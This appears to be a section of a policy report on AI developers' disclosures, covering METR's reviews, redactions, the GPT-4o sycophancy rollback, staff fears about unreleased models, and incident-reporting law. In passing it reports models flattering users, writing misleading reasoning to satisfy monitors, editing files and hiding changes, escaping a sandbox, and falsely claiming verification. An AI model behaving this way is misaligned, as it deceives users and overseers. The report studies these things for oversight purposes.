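METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

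METR's point is strong, because the public wording would fit an acceleration of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97. An acceleration of 1.2 would be far below Anthropic's threshold, but 1.97 would be only 1.5% below it, a gap smaller than any plausible measurement error. The public sentence was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. Readers of the Fable 5.1 card, published two weeks later, learned only that Anthropic did "not observe a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration."

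When METR published its own assessment in November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It shared its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

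Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety. A detailed measure of research speed might reveal which methods produce the largest gains, and competitors who copied them would hasten the rapid progress that the threshold is meant to detect. Redaction rights also make it easier for a company to share confidential material with outside reviewers. Without them, Anthropic might have shown METR much less, and the public would have neither the evidence nor an outside opinion of it.

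Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of ambiguous evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the low end of the range for the acceleration at about 1.3×. The range therefore runs from well below Anthropic's threshold to above it, and outsiders lack the data to narrow it. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That may be the most important finding for anyone planning ahead, and Mowshowitz regrets that redactions affect it too.

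Anthropic doesn't redact everything this heavily. Two weeks before the acceleration assessment, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication review. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered misalignment risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where it notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

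The comparison is imperfect because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal Risk Report and so had less confidential information to reveal. Still, it suggests that Anthropic is more willing to publish evidence of misbehavior than evidence of research speed. That makes commercial sense, because competitors gain little from learning that Claude sometimes invents approvals.

Secrecy about methods also does not explain every omission. Without describing any indicator or technique, Anthropic could have told the public that its estimate was just under 2 and might be above it. Readers in August would then have known that the company was close to its threshold. They had to wait until November for METR's review and Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold.

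### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

Sometimes a company collects an informal warning and then decides not to act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

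Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check." Some testers said that the model felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-deployment test that tracked sycophancy.

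The company had to decide whether a few subjective impressions from testers were enough reason to hold back an update with good numbers, and it chose to launch. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. In an account published on May 2, it called the launch "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed something its other measures had missed.

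OpenAI treated the change as a routine update, so the testers' unease would probably not have appeared in a system card even if the company had wanted to publish it. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes had too little detail.

The warning is easy to overrate in hindsight. "Slightly off" does not identify a danger, and a reader who saw those words in April 2025 would hardly have predicted what followed. OpenAI's account also omits how often testers had felt the same about updates that proved harmless. The comment was weak evidence if testers made it often, but if they had never made it before, OpenAI had good reason to stop and ask what they meant.

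OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and explain the known limitations of smaller updates.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, shows that OpenAI closed that specific gap by scoring answers for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, about 64% lower. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These results are useful, but they replace the testers' impression with a number, and the card has no section on what hands-on testers thought of GPT-5. In the GPT-6 Astra card a year later, OpenAI made much more use of its employees' experience,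 but mainly for measurement, by replaying 54,218 of their past tasks.

Cards are also a poor way to check whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. If testers' doubts stopped a launch, there would be no card. For models that do launch, OpenAI could state whether any tester recommended a delay, why, and what changed as a result.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, the news site Axios reported much more serious doubts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or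 control in internal tests.

According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

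An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company disputes that employees hold these views.

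The article is good evidence of serious concern at both companies, but it can't show how common that concern is. "Many" could mean 5% of the staff or 60%. Some of the sources work outside the two companies, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter than unworried people. A card's summary of casual reports has the same weaknesses. The important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI had no say in which remarks Axios printed.

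### Where such views could appear

A company may never write a system card for a model it keeps internal. If employees' doubts persuade it to hold a model back, there may be no card to record those doubts, though that is where they would most naturally appear.

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to covering what the cards leave out. The August report has sections on unreleased models and on the review that precedes internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one of these models, which appears to be more powerful than the Mythos models. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, Anthropic's internal engineering test, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and that Anthropic first deployed it only in parts of the company with better controls.

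The report also shows that Anthropic will publish embarrassing material that isn't specific to one release. It discloses an eleven-month lapse that became the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

But a risk report may appear too late. The report published on August 14 came out about six months after the previous one and covered the period up to July 15. If the next report follows the same schedule, a concern raised in late July would not become public until February. A company can train a model, use it widely and replace it in that time.

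A risk report also presents the company's conclusion and may not show how many employees disagree with it. The review before internal use would be a better place to find dissent. According to Mowshowitz, the review of Model 2 was much shorter than a full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. It relied mainly on evidence from older snapshots. Anthropic has described that process publicly, but a summary of discussions can leave out the objections and how many people raised them.

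An outside reviewer could ask employees directly and publish their answers. METR has already interviewed an Anthropic researcher for the Fable 5.1 card. Such interviews would work best under terms like those for METR's November assessment, which let the reviewer disclose any redactions. If the company had a veto instead, it could stop the whole review, and readers might never know it had existed.

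Therefore, no document that Anthropic or OpenAI regularly publishes is certain to record such views. Anthropic could report them the way it reports expert ratings in its biology tests. The Fable 5.1 card plots each expert's rating of the model's help with weapons scenarios as a separate dot, which shows disagreement that an average would hide. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a score of 0.

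The company could also survey employees who have used an unreleased model for at least 20 hours, asking each how likely it is that the company could release the model safely with its current protections. The next risk report could include every answer. The survey would have to be anonymous, because these employees would be judging their employer's most valuable product, and many probably own shares in the company.

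## How the published record is checked

Readers of a system card can't see the Slack messages, survey forms and session records behind it, so they depend on checks by those who can. METR has seen some of this material as an outside reviewer. Anthropic also has one of its own models compare a draft of the card's alignment chapter with internal discussions. Regulators in Europe and the United States receive some reports that the public does not.

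### What METR sees and what it may publish

METR's access has varied between reviews. For a pilot review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review. In its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

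The review of the February 2026 Risk Report is the best documented. It began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small group at METR a non-public document with the staff survey's questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. The group could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft of its review on April 14, then published the review on May 8.

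Anthropic and METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could disclose any removals, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, which METR attributes to the process still being a pilot. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

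METR's access led to a correction that no outside reader could have made, because METR learned of the missing survey answer from private correspondence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave other internal evidence out of the report.

The review took nine weeks. Anthropic's staff had begun using Claude Mythos Preview ten days before the review started, and the model's system card came out a month before the review ended. METR's conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so when published it did not apply to the strongest model in use at the company.

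The table compares this review with two later ones.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (published May 2026) | Survey details, an internal review, some data on the pace of research | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report (published October 2026) | The internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
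| Pace of research at Anthropic (published November 2026) | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, interviews, the private August report | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the terms of the October review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expected the terms to differ for later work. In November, METR saw much more but could publish a smaller share of what it relied on.

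METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work but received free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says on its website that several AI companies have given it access and tokens. It also needs companies to keep inviting it to do reviews, which could make it cautious. The November findings contradicted Anthropic's public position, which is some evidence that it has not become so.

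### METR's test of Mythos 5.1 before release

For the Fable 5.1 card, METR had much less time. It could use Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days. METR relied mainly on the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire about capabilities and control, and an interview with one member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research ability. Anthropic printed METR's statement in the card.

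METR added three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on one of them, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 fell short of experts on the other two, the judgement-heavy tests mentioned earlier. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

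Two footnotes limit what readers can conclude from this. In one, METR says it used another source that it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. In the other, it says it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Anthropic writes in its executive summary that METR's findings are consistent with its own assessment that the model is well below its researchers in ability and speeds up research "in line with current trends." METR's findings support the first claim. Support for the second is less clear, because METR also wrote that the training contest result was consistent with "an above-trend increase in specific capabilities relevant for AI R&D," which the summary does not mention.

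### METR's November findings on the pace of research

Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Earlier in the year, METR had used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

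Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks, on which AI models are strongest.

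The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's capability index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

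When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR could also test the Fable 5.1 card's claim that Mythos Preview's leap in ability appeared to be "a one-time event" that raised the trend line without speeding up later progress. Mowshowitz considers this reading defensible based on the public models alone. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and it could date each by when most employees received it. With those models included, a lasting acceleration looked more plausible than a single jump, which outsiders could not have learned from the card.

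METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and stressed that this was uncertain. If the pace of research rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would be 1.2, which makes the progress multiplier about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Research can therefore move twice as fast while AI by itself contributes less than a doubling. With the same 80% share, an overall pace of 1.3 gives a multiplier of about 1.2, and a pace of 3 gives about 2.1. METR did not publish this calculation, which ignores any help that AI already gave in the earlier period.

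The assessment also drew on informal evidence from staff. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup. In Slack polls where staff voted with emoji, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. With the elasticity of 0.19 reconstructed earlier, a 12× productivity gain would give a progress multiplier of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 above. The agreement may be a coincidence, since none of the inputs is precise. But the polls show that Anthropic staff were still sharing their impressions after the company had stopped publishing a productivity survey.

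METR could tell that the public August report understated the acceleration only because it had also read the private version.

An informed reader could still learn a lot from public text alone. The day after METR published, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. As she reads Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

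The comparison is with the "fastest" earlier rate, so if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, as METR's lower all-developer figure might suggest, twice that rate would not be enough. The redacted evidence may settle the question, but outsiders can't check it. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

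### A Claude model reviews the draft

Since at least June 2026, Anthropic has also used a model as a reviewer. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment," and a model reviewed a draft of the alignment chapter for Opus 5. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic still calls the practice experimental.

For that card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment. Mythos 5 could also use subagents to investigate particular points. Anthropic asked it to judge whether the draft materially misrepresented the internal discussions, left out important concerns or had some other important flaw, rather than to look for typos or minor mistakes.

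In the prompt, Anthropic also said that it did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not stand behind. It also did not want to publish anything false or importantly misleading, but otherwise preferred to be as open as possible. It asked Mythos 5 for a short opinion that it could print under the same limits, and told it to avoid reading discussion of earlier reviews so that the opinion would be fresh.

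Mythos 5's review described the draft as "an accurate and unusually candid summary." According to the review, Anthropic reported regressions as plainly as improvements, and the figures the model spot-checked matched the underlying data. Anthropic had corrected one comparison during drafting after finding a bug in an evaluation.

Its reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy," and it named three omissions:

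- Anthropic's staff had grouped the partner's sandbox incident with two similar observations, which the draft covered only in aggregate.
- The draft did not mention a borderline result from the automated audit about sensitive content.
- The list of the audit's blind spots left out some that staff had identified, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors.

Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and published a reply on each omission. It cited the need for third-party approval and said that neither of the two observations was as concerning as the incident it had reported. This is reasonable, but readers have to trust Anthropic's ranking because they cannot see the cases themselves.

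Anthropic replied that the difference in the audit result was within the noise, meaning that chance could explain it. But its executive summary does report one such difference, that Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions was slightly below that of Mythos 5, "within error bars." A within-noise result may still be too minor to print, but deciding that requires judging its importance as well as its size.

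Anthropic replied that the main internal discussion of blind spots was about behaviors too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterize, which it considers an inherent limitation of behavioral tests. This only partly addresses the objection. Coverage can also be thin because Anthropic has written too few scenarios for a behavior, and writing more would help. Even a limitation that nobody can fix should be listed so that readers know what the audit might miss.

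### How independent is the reviewing model?

Anthropic trained Mythos 5, chose which channels it could read, wrote its instructions and published its opinion, and any of these could affect the result. If staff discussed a serious concern in a private channel or in person, the model would not have seen it. Anthropic describes one opinion from one instance of the model, so readers don't know whether a second instance would have raised other concerns. The instance was also writing for publication under Anthropic's limits, which may be why it described the audit result so vaguely.

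Choosing Mythos 5 over the new model, Mythos 5.1, was sensible because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5 did not show this bias. But a model might grade other models' transcripts fairly and still be too generous toward its developer's account of them.

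In the sample of 886 everyday uses described earlier, the same underlying model sometimes claimed to have verified things it had not, which is another reason to be cautious about its statement that the spot-checked figures were correct. That statement would be more convincing if Anthropic had said which figures the model checked, and if a person had rechecked some of them.

The review is still useful. An employee would need days to read everything Mythos 5 searched, and might hesitate to criticize colleagues in a published document. Without the review, readers would not have known that the two partner observations existed. The reviewer of the Opus 5 draft also caught a substantive problem, the understated retractions mentioned earlier.

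The review's greatest weakness is its scope. Mythos 5 reviewed only the alignment chapter, but METR's most important correction concerned AI research. If Anthropic had also given the model the chapter on research ability and the private August report, the model could have checked whether "not yet by a factor of 2" conveyed how close the estimate was. Anthropic could also have let METR write the prompt and choose the channels, which would have taken little effort and made the review considerably more independent.

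### What three laws and codes require

Anthropic's compliance framework covers the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, among others. Developers can follow the voluntary EU code to show that they meet the EU AI Act. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows it after amendments, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

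| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer describes to the EU's AI Office how it has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries of any assessments | Similar to California |
| Incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
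| Samples of model output | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Not required | Not required |
| Outside assessment | Required, with exceptions | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but need not use any | Similar to California |
| Staff impressions or surveys | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A California developer can publish its required transparency report as part of a system card. It sends summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Under the EU code, the developer sends the full model report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Regulators may therefore know more about internal use than the card's readers.

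The definitions of an incident are narrow. The EU code mainly covers serious harm, such as deaths or disrupted infrastructure, and serious security breaches, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. California has four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

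The fourth category comes closest to covering the incidents in Anthropic's cards. When an early version of Mythos Preview edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history, it was arguably deceiving its developer during ordinary work. But Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe very low, so it could reasonably decide that the episode did not qualify. The sandbox escape happened in a test, and the partner's incident involved no attempt to hide. California's law probably did not require any of the incidents described in earlier sections to be reported, and the public would learn of them only from the system card.

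The EU's requirement for random samples is the most relevant to the problem of selected examples, because it prevents a developer from choosing its favorite outputs or most shareable failures. Five samples are enough to show what ordinary output looks like, but they will usually miss a rare problem. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five will show it. If it misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%. The requirement applies to evaluations, so it does not give the AI Office a random sample of staff members' everyday sessions.

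### Staff concerns under the law

None of the three requires a developer to survey its staff or to publish their impressions. The EU code mentions interviews and surveys as possible ways to learn about risks, and user feedback as a way to monitor a model after release. A developer could choose to include its own employees in these.

California protects some employees who speak up. Large developers must provide an anonymous way for staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents to report a serious danger internally. The developer must update the employee on its response every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter. This could have helped employees like those who told Axios that unreleased models were unsafe, if safety was part of their job. It would do little for a tester who thinks a model feels "slightly off," because that is far short of a specific and substantial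 danger to the public.

California law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's claim that no survey participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold was part of an argument about catastrophic risk, so the rule could apply. But a case would be weak, because METR agreed with the conclusion the claim supported, even though it considered the claim itself inaccurate. Vague phrases such as "scattered reports" are even harder to challenge because they are difficult to prove false.

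### Corrections after publication

Anthropic lists changes to a published card in a changelog at the front. The Fable 5 card came out on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic logged changes on June 11 and June 25. Many are trivial, such as American spellings, a broken link, and charts labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable." Others affect how to read a result. For one benchmark, Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the tests.

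The most important correction changed one word in the executive summary, which had called the alignment risk "low" where the chapter said "very low." Anthropic corrected the summary after 16 days. In the Fable 5.1 card that September, Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low." Someone comparing that card with the uncorrected June summary would have seen "low" in both and missed the increase.

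The changelog also covers changes to the product. By June 11, Anthropic had altered a safeguard that limits the model's help with building competing AI systems, so it rewrote the descriptions of that safeguard throughout the card. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard. The changelog records the removal without repeating the footnote's text, so readers need an old copy of the card to see it.

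Some corrections appear only when a later model comes out. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says that Gray Swan, a security testing company, found an error in its results for earlier cards. Runs labeled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering. Anthropic corrected the figures in the new card, but readers of an old card could still rely on the wrong label unless Anthropic has updated that card too.

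Informal observations seldom appear in these logs. The misattributed quotation in the Mythos Preview card was an exception, since staff can check a quotation against its source. The uncorrected survey result in the Opus 4.6 card is more typical. A phrase like "frequent concerns" is even less likely to be corrected, because there is no published count to correct.
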